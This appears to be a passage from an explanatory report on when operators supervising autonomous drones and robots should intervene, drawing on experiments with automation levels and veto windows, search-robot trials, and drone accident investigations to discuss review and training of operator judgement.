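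For a fleet, the model's main weakness is that workload is random and doesn't rise with the number of aircraft. A more useful version would make high workload more likely when two UAVs need pictures at the same time. The planner could then delay one UAV slightly so the operator doesn't have to rush both pictures.

### Ratios outside the laboratory

According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on software agents for critical operations, a person in the United States needs a waiver to fly, be in charge of, or act as visual observer for two small civilian drones at once. Military drones also started with at least one operator per aircraft. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has since demonstrated one commander supervising several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS.

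One person can supervise many more vehicles than this, though perhaps not comfortably. *GURU* also cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, and their workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Supervising that many vehicles doesn't show that the person could have intervened properly in any of them.

*Computing on the Fly* (2026), a paper on the future of drone computing, describes a move towards "m:N" operation, in which several operators share a larger number of drones, and predicts fewer operators and more drones. Sharing a fleet could shorten queues because a free operator can take the next request. But the teams guarding the building found that people also need a clear way to know who is dealing with what.

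Published ratios of drones to operators are scarce for working delivery and inspection fleets, and they are hard to judge without knowing how often the aircraft need help. If a company wants one person to supervise 20 drones and each interaction takes 30 seconds, the basic formula gives a required neglect time of nine and a half minutes. Adding 30 seconds of waiting to each interaction raises it to 19 minutes. A regulator would also need to know how many drones have needed help at once, especially in bad weather.

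The proposed US rules on flights beyond the operator's sight would require a flight coordinator to "directly oversee aircraft operations and intervene to ensure safe conditions, if necessary", as quoted in Railway Age's *FAA, TSA Eye ‘Beyond Visual Line of Sight’ Drone Operations Rule*. A coordinator with 20 drones can meet that requirement only if few of them need help at once, or if the drones can stay safe while they wait.

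## What operator involvement does to speed and error

Checking or correcting the software takes the operator time, and may prevent a mistake or cause one. Researchers have measured these effects by varying how much of the work people did and leaving the rest to the software. The results depend heavily on what the operator was doing.

### Four levels of help at MIT

Cummings and Mitchell took their waiting times from an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 12 people each supervised four simulated UAVs. Mitchell and colleagues used the same experiment to compare how well people did with four levels of automated help.

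| Level on Sheridan's scale | What the operator saw | Who fired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A table of targets and times | The operator |
| 2 | The same information as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| 4 | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and a suggestion to postpone a target | The operator |
| 6 | The timeline, with a countdown of up to 30 seconds before each action | The software, unless the operator vetoed it |

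In both the quieter and the busier session, people could earn from 0 to 1,000 points for destroying the right targets on time and checking the damage afterwards.

The level of help made no significant difference to the score in the quieter session. In the busier one, the management-by-exception group (level 6) scored significantly higher than the group with suggestions, but not significantly higher than the groups with the plain table or timeline. Its aircraft also spent the least time waiting. The pace of the session affected the score more clearly than the level of help did.

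The group with suggestions did worst when it was busy, largely because its members kept asking to postpone attacks to perfect the schedule. Under the simulator's formula, a request made five minutes before the deadline had a 49% chance of approval, and one made a minute before had a 12% chance. Operators often kept asking until the last moment while other aircraft needed attention.

The timeline also drew attention away from the map, and some people at levels 2 and 4 flew their aircraft through marked threats. People with the plain table had to compare its times with the clock on the map screen, so they kept looking at both.

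Some operators did better by giving up part of the job. One lost track of an aircraft and left it circling for more than seven minutes, but kept two others close to their best routes. Another tried to rescue all four aircraft and kept missing deadlines, but improved dramatically after giving up on one aircraft's targets.

### A better average and a worse worst case

Orders occasionally removed a target from the mission shortly before the attack. Participants still attacked such targets, which the report's summary calls "friendly", eight times, seven of them in the busier session. The group with the plain table made the most of these errors, and the management-by-exception group made more than either group in between. With only eight errors, the differences between levels could easily be chance (p = 0.878).

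Mitchell and colleagues think the management-by-exception group had become complacent and left the firing to the software. The plain-table group's problem was that its members were busy and had settled into an automatic routine of scanning and firing.

The management-by-exception group correctly canceled 13 actions, but used the veto box for only five. For the other eight, they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Removing the target may be the safer habit, because it doesn't depend on responding within a 30-second countdown.

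A session could score highly despite a wrong strike. Each wrong strike took 45 points off the unscaled score, as many as an average target was worth, so an otherwise perfect session with one wrong strike would still have scored more than 950.

A design can improve the average result while making the worst result more common. For example, suppose operators supervise 1,000 planned attacks, and headquarters cancels 20 of them at the last minute. The figures below are assumed.

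| | Operator approves each attack | Software attacks unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Valid attacks missed through delay | 100 | 40 |
| Cancelled attacks carried out | 2 | 4 |
| Total loss if a wrong strike is as bad as 1 missed target | 102 | 44 |
| Total loss if it is as bad as 30 | 160 | 160 |
| Total loss if it is as bad as 100 | 300 | 440 |

The faster design looks more than twice as good if a wrong strike counts the same as a missed target, but it is clearly worse if a wrong strike is 100 times as bad. Comparisons of designs should therefore consider serious errors separately, as well as the overall score.

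A designer can use different levels of automation for different tasks. Mitchell and colleagues suggest keeping the high level for routine work and using a different kind of support for critical events. On the power-line flight, the software could trigger the camera by itself but require the operator's approval before descending over a road.

This experiment had three people per level and about two hours of training, which is too little to determine which level is best. It also didn't include management by consent (level 5), so it provides no direct comparison between consent and a veto.

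### One useful instruction

An operator can improve a plan with very little involvement. In *Sliding Autonomy for UAV Path-Planning*, Lin and Goodrich (2015) asked 26 students to plan one-hour flights in search of a missing person. The results show what a person can add to a planning program, but they offer little evidence about emergencies because the students worked before the simulated flight.

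Each student had five minutes per plan and a map showing where the person was likely to be. One scenario was invented, and the other came from a real search for an elderly couple in Virginia. The real scenario also had a second map, which showed where vegetation would make people harder to see.

The students used three methods in both scenarios. They steered the aircraft with arrow keys, joined ready-made search patterns, or chose an end point and a time limit and let the software draw the path. With the last method, they saw the path change immediately and could approve it or try again.

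The score was the chance of finding the person, as a percentage of the best result any student achieved in that scenario.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Student steers with arrow keys | 59.4% |
| Student joins search patterns | 72.8% |
| Student sets end points and times, software draws the path | 94.6% |
| Software alone, invented scenario | 96.1% |
| Software alone, Virginia scenario | 78.3% |

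Working with the software, 23 of the 26 students made better plans than the software did alone in the invented scenario, and 24 did so in the Virginia one. They took about as long as with the other methods. They missed just over half of the questions in a chat window whichever method they used, so making better plans didn't worsen their performance on this second task.

Lin and Goodrich conclude that a student and the software together did better than either alone, but this depends on the software. They chose a planner fast enough to respond while the student moved the controls. A slower program, which repeatedly improved routes from several planners, beat the average student-and-software team by about five percentage points in the Virginia scenario. The students were therefore partly making up for the weaknesses of a fast planner.

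Most of the students' input may also have been unnecessary. When a person gave the software only one end point, its best path out of three tries scored 99.5% in the invented scenario and 98.6% in the Virginia one. Most students gave the software more instructions than that, but only two scored higher in the first scenario and four in the second.

A single instruction can be valuable because it can give the software information it couldn't get otherwise. If searchers on the ground find a piece of clothing by a stream, the operator can set the end point there and leave the route to the planner. Some students instead struggled to control the route themselves, because the software suggested paths they didn't understand.

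### Sixteen search missions with real robots

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied how a capable robot team performs when its operator isn't allowed to intervene. Their 16 missions followed the rules of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which robots search tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks, drills and mannequins.

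Four of the missions were earlier cave runs, which the researchers analysed afterwards. The operator drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes out of about four hours. Sending robots to new areas led to two extra finds, but all four runs ended with the same score.

The other 12 missions formed six pairs for a controlled comparison. Two expert operators, each with about 100 hours of experience, supervised three or four ground robots for 30 minutes while the robots looked for 16 objects. In one mission of each pair, the operator could direct or drive the robots, while in the other they explored by themselves. In both missions, the operator confirmed or rejected the objects the robots reported, because the detection software gave so many false alarms.

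| Course and operator | Objects found when the operator could intervene | Objects found when the robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

The paper gives the robots' total as 81, which appears to include two objects reported just after time ran out on course 2. With or without those two, most of the operators' advantage came from one pair of missions, in which an added obstacle had left only a narrow gap. The robots could get past it to explore the area beyond only with an operator's help. In three of the six pairs, being able to intervene made no difference to the number of objects found.

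The effect on speed was mixed too. Teams with an operator made their first find after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, 38 seconds sooner than the robots alone. But when the operator was also directing robots, they took 1 minute 43 seconds to first look at a new report, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they handled only reports. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit the report, compared with 31 seconds.

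The operators helped the robots find things sooner but were slower to act on what they found. In a real rescue, a team might do better with one person directing the robots and another checking the pictures. Speed at this stage wasn't a goal of the experiment, though, so the operators had little reason to hurry.

Safety problems were too rare to compare properly. The researchers counted two emergency stops with an operator directing the robots and three without.

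### Why the operators stepped in

Operators in the controlled missions drove a robot by hand for only about two minutes on average. Most of the time they gave it a task or a priority area and let it navigate on its own. They told Robinson and colleagues that they intervened to send robots to promising areas, get them through narrow gaps and save time near the end of a mission.

Some reasons for intervening had less to do with the robots. One operator said that "panic" could make them switch to manual driving when time was short and objects were still missing. Another felt more of an urge to intervene when in a worse mood after some robot trouble.

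Taking over could also do damage. On an earlier cave run, operators who didn't trust the automation took manual control and rolled robots over, breaking hardware. But in one of the controlled missions without intervention, an operator watched a robot walk into long grass and fall, and said he would have moved it away.

Watching the robots work alone made the operators more willing to trust them. One concluded that it was best to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". This is useful advice for a capable system, but the operator still has to recognise a clear-cut reason. One robot with a motor fault gave no alert, so its operator discovered the problem only after noticing that it hadn't moved.

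The comparison has two weaknesses. Every operator did the mission with intervention first, so they already knew the course when they checked reports in the second mission. The robots also moved on the ground, where a stuck robot can usually wait for help, but a fixed-wing UAV cannot stop in front of an obstacle while its operator examines a picture.

### How often to ask the operator

An operator can also become a bottleneck when the software prompts for input too often. Work by Cummings and colleagues, cited by Lin and Goodrich, found that rapid replanning can overload one person controlling several vehicles and make the whole system perform worse.

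Suppose the software proposes a new plan every 30 seconds and the operator needs 20 seconds to check each one. Checking then takes up two-thirds of the operator's time. If the software proposes a plan every two minutes, checking takes up one-sixth. The longer interval is better in calm conditions, where a new plan may save only a few seconds of flight, but it would be too long if a crane had just gone up on the route.

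It therefore makes more sense for the software to prompt the operator when something important has changed than at fixed intervals. For example, it could wait until a new plan would save at least a minute, but prompt the operator immediately if the current plan has become unsafe.

More automation doesn't always shorten the operator's check. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of US Air Force experiments with simulated UAVs. In one, people took longer to choose routes when the automation was high, because they spent time checking the suggestions of an imperfect aid. Showing them why the software preferred a route would have helped.

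In another experiment, people assigned new tasks to the UAVs and then changed the routes to match. They finished both steps faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other mostly manual. A follow-up with a heavier workload gave similar results. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that mixed levels made it harder to remember what the software was doing. For instance, an operator who approves routes but not task assignments may wait to approve an assignment that doesn't need approval.

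### Veto windows

A short veto window limits mission delays, but an operator who doesn't have time to understand an action hasn't meaningfully consented to it by not vetoing it.

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong. An operator who looks at a wrong action always recognises it eventually, within 10 seconds in half of cases, within 20 seconds in 90% and within 40 seconds in 99%. The table shows how many wrong actions would go ahead.

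| Veto window | Operator looks at every action | Operator looks at half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10 | 15 |
| 20 s | 2 | 11 |
| 40 s | 0.2 | 10.1 |

If the operator looks at every action, doubling the window from 10 to 20 seconds prevents eight wrong actions, and doubling it again to 40 seconds prevents fewer than two more. If the operator looks at only half of the actions, 10 wrong ones would still go through even with a very long window. To prevent those, the designer has to get the operator to look at more of the actions or reduce the number that need attention.

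Several windows can also be open at once. If three UAVs start 30-second countdowns at the same time and the operator needs 12 seconds to judge each action, the operator can judge only two. The third action goes ahead without a check, although the record would show that the operator didn't object. Under management by consent, the third UAV would have waited for the operator's approval.

A window for the operator to intervene doesn't have to slow the mission. The MIT software had the scheduled time of each attack, so it could start the countdown beforehand. On the power-line flight, the planner could likewise announce a detour a minute before the turn. But for a sudden problem, such as an aircraft approaching head-on, every second of the window delays the response.

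The designer could also add a button that lets the operator approve the action before the countdown ends. This saves time when the operator has already checked the action, but a busy operator may start pressing the button automatically, as people did in the combat-aircraft experiment that Cummings and colleagues describe.

### Speed and judgement in war

The pressure to shorten these checks is greatest in war. Mitchell and colleagues describe network-centric warfare, a military plan to link forces so that they can share information and act faster. They warn that more information and a faster pace could make the people who interpret that information a major bottleneck.

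One example is the officer in charge of a ship's air defences, who identifies unknown aircraft, sends warnings and orders defensive weapons to launch. If the officer has too much to do, friendly aircraft may get their orders too late and the enemy may sink the ship. The officer may also fail to stop a weapon aimed at an airliner. The risk of delay is a reason to let machines act faster, but a person still needs enough time to think to prevent a mistaken attack.

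The number of decisions and the time available for each are separate problems. Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour and a proper review takes two minutes. One reviewer can handle 30, so after an hour another 30 are waiting. Two reviewers could just keep up. This is a problem of volume, and a commander can solve it with more reviewers or fewer proposals.

If each decision has to come within 40 seconds, extra reviewers don't help, because each review still takes two minutes. Against an incoming missile, people may realistically be able to decide only beforehand what the system can shoot at and where. An attack on a building that will still be there tomorrow has no such deadline, unless the commander sets one.

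The strongest argument for speed is that delay can also kill people. An operator who spends two minutes confirming a correct missile warning hasn't made anyone safer. This argument applies best to defence against fast weapons, where the possible targets are few and easy to tell apart, and is weaker when the software has to decide whether someone on the ground is a fighter.

The argument for human judgement is that a person may know or notice something the system doesn't, such as an order that has just changed. Lin and Goodrich also quote an earlier paper's point that "only people are held responsible for consequences". It would be unfair to blame an operator for an attack if they had only 10 seconds to understand it.

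The MIT experiment gives a little support to both sides. Letting the software fire reduced delays, but the faster pace led to significantly more wrong strikes across all groups combined. The experiment included no return fire, so it can't show how many lives a faster response might save.

### When involvement is worth the time

Involvement helped most when the operator could supply something the software lacked. A person got robots past a narrow gap, and choosing one good end point greatly improved a search plan. These interventions were brief, and the software did most of the remaining work.

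Operator involvement mainly added delay when the software was already doing well, or when the operator kept trying to improve a plan that was good enough. In the last pair of robot missions, both teams found all 16 objects, but the robots working alone finished about four minutes sooner. Their operator said afterwards that they had done exactly what he would have done.

A short delay can still be useful if it helps the operator understand what comes next. In another experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people switched from one UAV's camera to another's. The screen either changed immediately or took several seconds to zoom out over the new area and back in. The slower change helped people decide where to point the second camera. The results also supported letting them control the wide view, so they could look for landmarks before zooming in.

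## Training the judgement and reviewing it after the flight

The outcome of a flight is a poor guide to whether the operator was right to intervene. On the flight towards the mast, an operator who holds at every warning will usually stop a healthy aircraft. Holding is still a sound choice each time, because a 19% chance of a fault justifies it and the operator can't yet tell which warnings are real.

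Bad decisions can also end well. An operator who ignores five of these warnings in a row has about a one in three chance of never hitting the mast, and may then conclude that the warnings are worthless.

Reviewers who know the outcome of a flight tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. They can help counter it by writing down what the screen showed at each moment, what the crew had told the operator and how many seconds were left. Better still, other operators can look at the same screens without knowing the outcome and say what they would have done.

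A reviewer should judge at least two decisions in the Orlando drone show separately. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* says the 500 drones did not rise in even layers at lift-off, an early sign that something was wrong. After the collisions, the pilot decided that letting the show finish was safer than pausing it, given the steps involved in pausing, the drones still in the air and their planned paths. The remaining drones landed without further trouble, but a reviewer shouldn't take that as proof that he was right to continue, or the boy's injury as proof that he could have stopped the show in time.

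### Four outcomes

An intervention is needed if the flight would otherwise end in a loss that some available action could prevent. A reviewer can then sort cases into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example on the flight towards the mast |
|---|---|---|
| Needed and timely | The action prevented the loss | The position is wrong, and the aircraft climbs clear |
| Needed but late | The action came too late to prevent the loss | The operator orders the climb two seconds before impact |
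| Unneeded | The flight would have been fine without the action | The operator orders a hold, but the position was right all along |
| Needed but missing | Nobody acted, although an action would have helped | The operator dismisses a true warning |

These outcomes describe what happened, not how well the operator judged the situation. A hold can be a good decision even if it turns out to be unneeded, and failing to make a needed one can be nobody's fault if there was no sign of trouble.

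Even a necessary and timely intervention can destroy the aircraft. In December 2025, a faulty navigation module took a fixed-wing test aircraft out of its geofence over Salisbury Plain in southern England. According to *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the operator failed to regain control, confirmed that the aircraft was not over a populated area and then terminated the flight. The aircraft fell vertically and hurt nobody.

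In the second Amazon collision in Arizona, an intervention was needed but nobody made it. Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025) reprints the NTSB's timeline. Amazon's ground crew scanned the area for obstacles at about 6.58, at least half an hour before the crane went up. The first drone's data stopped at 9.49, and the second drone left the delivery centre more than seven minutes later.

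Whether a supervisor made a mistake by letting the drone leave depends on what the screen showed during those seven minutes, which the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't cover. Data may stop because of a lost radio link rather than a crash, but either is a good reason to wait before sending another drone the same way.

### Why experience can teach the wrong lesson

Suppose the operator of the power-line flight moves the route away from the wires when the autopilot is using 85% of its available bank angle. The autopilot never reaches its limit, so nobody finds out whether it would have flown the original route safely. Dekker and Woods noticed this difficulty with early interventions. As a result, an operator can make hundreds of them without learning which ones were necessary.

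A near miss is easy to remember, so an operator who acted late and missed the wires by three metres will probably act earlier next time. That flight will also end safely, whether or not the operator needed to intervene, and so will most later flights. The operator may end up intervening at the slightest deviation, with a record of safe flights that appears to justify it.

Two accidents involving the DJI M30T drone show how a lesson from one flight can be wrong for another. In October 2025, one M30T was flying back at low level in Kettering when its battery ran low and it began an automatic return. According to a short AAIB entry (2026), it climbed and hit overhead power lines before anyone cancelled the return. Taken alone, this accident suggests that operators should cancel an automatic return sooner.

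Less than seven weeks later, another M30T began an automatic return while searching for a missing person at night in County Durham. This time the pilot cancelled the return, flew by hand and hit a power line that nobody had seen (AAIB, 2026). Both entries rely mostly on what the pilots reported, and the AAIB doesn't vouch for their accuracy. But it is clear enough that both pilots needed to know where the wires were, and a rule about when to cancel an automatic return can't replace that knowledge.

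### Replaying the flight without the intervention

A reviewer can recover some of the missing evidence by replaying the flight in a simulator. For the power-line flight, the reviewer loads the log, runs the simulation up to the intervention, then lets the simulated autopilot continue without the operator's route change. The exact wind over the next ridge is unknown, so the reviewer might repeat this 1,000 times with different gusts.

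If the aircraft drifts into the wires in 300 of 1,000 simulated runs without the intervention, the operator removed a 30% chance of a crash. Recording that percentage keeps more information than labelling the intervention "needed" or "unneeded", which requires the reviewer to choose a cut-off, such as 50%. Neither the percentage nor the label shows whether the decision was sound, because the operator had only the information on the screen.

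The result also depends on the simulator, and an accident near Coventry in March 2025 shows how a simulator could mislead. AAIB's *PW Orca* (2025) describes a 39-kilogram delivery aircraft whose motors stopped at a height of 60 metres when it came within radio range of a safety pilot. The safety pilot's controller was set to "disarm", which cut power to the motors and disabled the parachute.

The manufacturer had foreseen this situation and designed the software to ignore a controller that was already set to "disarm" when the aircraft came into range. But a November 2024 update added a 200-millisecond filter to remove glitches in the controller's signal, and the filter accidentally defeated the protection. The manufacturer had not retested the scenario. A simulator based on the design would have shown the aircraft continuing normally, so a reviewer using it would have concluded that nobody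 needed to intervene.

Replay is also less useful when the cause lies outside the simulated aircraft. In March 2025, a Velos V3 helicopter drone in Wales had several brief radio failures and began an automatic return. According to CHIRP, a British aviation safety charity, the pilot interrupted the planned landing to resume the route. The flight mode then changed without a command, and the aircraft dropped to the ground.

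The AAIB thinks that a newly fitted transponder probably contributed to interference with the UAV's controls. This interference could also have affected the landing, so the pilot's decision not to let the UAV land was not clearly a mistake. A simulator without the interference would show a safe landing, and one with it would need a realistic model of when the interference occurs.

Reviewers can partly check a simulator by replaying flights in which nobody intervened, since they know how those ended. If the simulator predicts crashes in 10 of 100 uneventful flights, it probably overestimates the risk and will make too many interventions look necessary. Passing this test in ordinary conditions doesn't show that it can simulate a rare fault accurately.

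### A review of forty interventions

Suppose a company replays 40 interventions and classifies 14 as needed and 26 as unneeded. It also replays flights without interventions and finds two cases in which one was needed but missing. This gives two measures:

- Share of interventions that were needed: 14 ÷ 40 = 35%
- Share of needs met: 14 ÷ (14 + 2) = 14 ÷ 16 = 87.5%

Neither the 35% nor the two missing interventions alone shows that the threshold is wrong, because neither figure includes the drawbacks of an intervention or the loss it might prevent. A manager who relied on only one of them might tell operators to wait for stronger evidence because of the 35%, or to act on weaker evidence because of the two missing interventions.

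The figures from the mast case are a penalty of 5 for each intervention, a penalty of 100 for a crash, and a 90% chance that a needed intervention works. Suppose a stricter threshold would prevent 11 unneeded interventions but also one that was needed.

| | Current threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 40 | 28 |
| Needed | 14 | 13 |
| Needed but missing | 2 | 3 |
| Share of interventions needed | 35% | 46% |
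| Share of needs met | 88% | 81% |
| Total expected loss if a crash costs 100 | 540 | 570 |
| Total expected loss if a crash costs 20 | 268 | 226 |

With the current threshold and a crash cost of 100, the total is 540, made up of 40 × 5 for the interventions, 1.4 × 100 for the interventions expected to fail and 2 × 100 for the missing interventions. The stricter threshold gives a higher total in this case but a lower one for a cheap aircraft over an empty field, although the two shares are the same in both cases.

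The 35% also averages over strong and weak evidence, while moving the threshold affects only the weakest cases. Suppose ten of the 40 interventions followed unmistakable signs and all ten were needed. Then four of the other 30 were needed, or 13%. This is still above the 5.6% at which a hold becomes worthwhile in the mast case, so the doubtful interventions would be justified as a group.

The 87.5% figure includes late interventions among the needs met. If two of the 14 came too late to help, the operators met only 12 of 16 needs, or 75%. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for 14 successes out of 16 runs from about 62% to 98%.

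Missing interventions are the hardest to count because nothing in the log marks them. If the company found its two by replaying a random quarter of its uneventful flights, there are probably about eight in all. That lowers the share of needed interventions that operators made to 14 out of 22, or 64%. A company that reviews only its interventions and crashes will overestimate its operators.

### A late termination at White Waltham

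The AAIB (2025) reported on an accident at White Waltham Airfield, west of London, in which the pilot tried to act at once but succeeded too late. CHIRP's *Software Coding?* reproduces the findings and adds comments from its advisory board. On 2 April 2024, a crew of three was testing new software for a Malloy T005, a drone with four electric motors. The update let the drone track and follow objects by camera in automatic mode.

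The drone couldn't get a satellite-positioning signal, so the crew couldn't set up a geofence. The pilot at first refused to fly. He changed his mind partly because the rules for this type of flight didn't require a geofence and the company had flown a T005 without one before. He also had several ways to trigger the flight termination system, which would bring the drone down in an emergency.

A first short flight went well. On the next one, the operator selected automatic mode, and the drone climbed and veered left because the software was commanding too much thrust. He shouted "kill, kill, kill" and tried to terminate the flight from his own controller, but the software ignored termination commands from that controller in automatic mode. The backup controller worked, but the drone hit two empty parked aircraft on its way down. Nobody was injured.

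This intervention was needed but came late. The pilot recognised the problem and chose to end the flight, so telling him to pay more attention wouldn't address the cause of the delay. He lost time because his command didn't work and the briefing hadn't prepared the crew well enough for the emergency procedure.

CHIRP's board thought the pilot should have switched automatic mode off as soon as the drone turned left. That would probably have let his own termination command work, and might have stopped the turn. This is a good rule for future tests, but the board admits nobody will ever know whether it would have solved the problem. The pilot had only two hours on this type, and the board thought the crew had prepared to use termination to respond to any problem.

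The decision to launch is easier to criticise without relying on hindsight, because the pilot knew that there was no geofence and had already recognised this as a reason not to fly. The board considers continuing without a satellite signal "probably the initial human error", and also suspects commercial pressure. The company's 13 safety actions included making both controllers able to terminate a flight in automatic mode, giving pilots more support for refusing to fly and requiring a review of emergency procedures before each flight.

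It also put its simulators under the same change process as its aircraft, so that they would match the finished product. This matters for replay as well as training, because the excess thrust came partly from a poorly tuned flight model, and a simulator using the same model could have reproduced the error.

### Training methods and their evidence

Instructors can train the judgement by injecting rare faults into ordinary practice flights without telling the operator. If every session contains a fault, operators learn to expect one, as NASA's pilots did with their conflicts. The practice should also include false warnings, with about four for every true one to match the mast monitor. At the real fault rate of 1% of legs, though, a trainee would fly 100 legs per fault, so the instructor has to make faults more common than they really are and explain this afterwards.

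Time-pressured scenarios let operators practise the whole sequence, from noticing a sign of trouble to checking that a command has worked. They are more useful if the instructor records how long each step takes. Suppose two operators take 30 seconds to respond. One takes 25 seconds to notice the problem and 5 to choose a response, while the other takes 8 seconds to notice it and 22 to choose. The first needs practice in monitoring, and the second in choosing a response.

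Some situations leave so little time to intervene that training has to concentrate on an earlier check. In April 2026, a Tekever AR3 stalled while changing from vertical to forward flight in Wales. An observer tried to release the parachute, but it didn't have time to open. According to the AAIB (2026), the pilot had missed a check that the aircraft was moving fast enough. The company now uses the case in its regular training.

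Operators also need practice in not intervening when the automation is working correctly. An instructor can show the autopilot making an odd but correct detour and count an unnecessary takeover as an error. Trainees also need to learn the automation's limits. In May 2026, a pilot surveying power lines in London relied on a DJI Mini 5's obstacle avoidance and hit one, because the system isn't designed to detect them.

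Manual-skill refreshers keep an operator able to fly if the software fails. But they should also cover switches between manual and automatic control, as an accident near Lincoln in 2023 shows. AAIB's *Malloy Aeronautics T150* (2024) reports that a company's pilots often flew this large drone in manual mode to keep up their skills. On the accident flight, the drone crossed its geofence and switched itself to an automatic return, in which the pilot's throttle has no effect.

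The pilot lowered the throttle and switched back to manual, at which point the low setting took effect and he lost control (AAIB, 2024). This was much the same mistake as at Nogales, with the controls in the wrong position for the handover. Regular manual flying hadn't prevented it, and the company has since stopped using manual mode.

It is much harder to say which of these methods improves takeover decisions. The accident reports give reasons for changing the training, but companies usually changed their software and procedures at the same time, so a later improvement wouldn't show which change had worked. Robinson and colleagues' operators trusted robots more after watching them work alone, which supports the idea of practising restraint, but the experiment had only two operators and didn't compare training methods.

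In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with suitable scenarios. Ten certificated drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. In some 15-minute trials, one drone's battery drained unusually fast, and in others worsening weather affected all four. The pilots could open a menu of ready-made responses, such as returning to base or landing immediately.

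In half of the trials, a software assistant also showed a risk score and recommended a response. The assistant made no significant difference to performance, workload, awareness or trust, but the experiment had ten participants and could easily have missed a modest effect. The experiment compared displays and gave everyone the same kind of training, so it can't show whether practice with rare faults or time pressure helps.

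However, its timing measures would suit a training experiment. Dulchinos and colleagues recorded how long pilots took to open a response after the problem began, and how long they then took to order it. Researchers could give two groups the same hours of practice, include unannounced faults for only one group, and test both a few weeks later. They would need to count unneeded interventions as well as missed ones. Otherwise, training that only made operators quicker to take over would look like it had improved their judgement.
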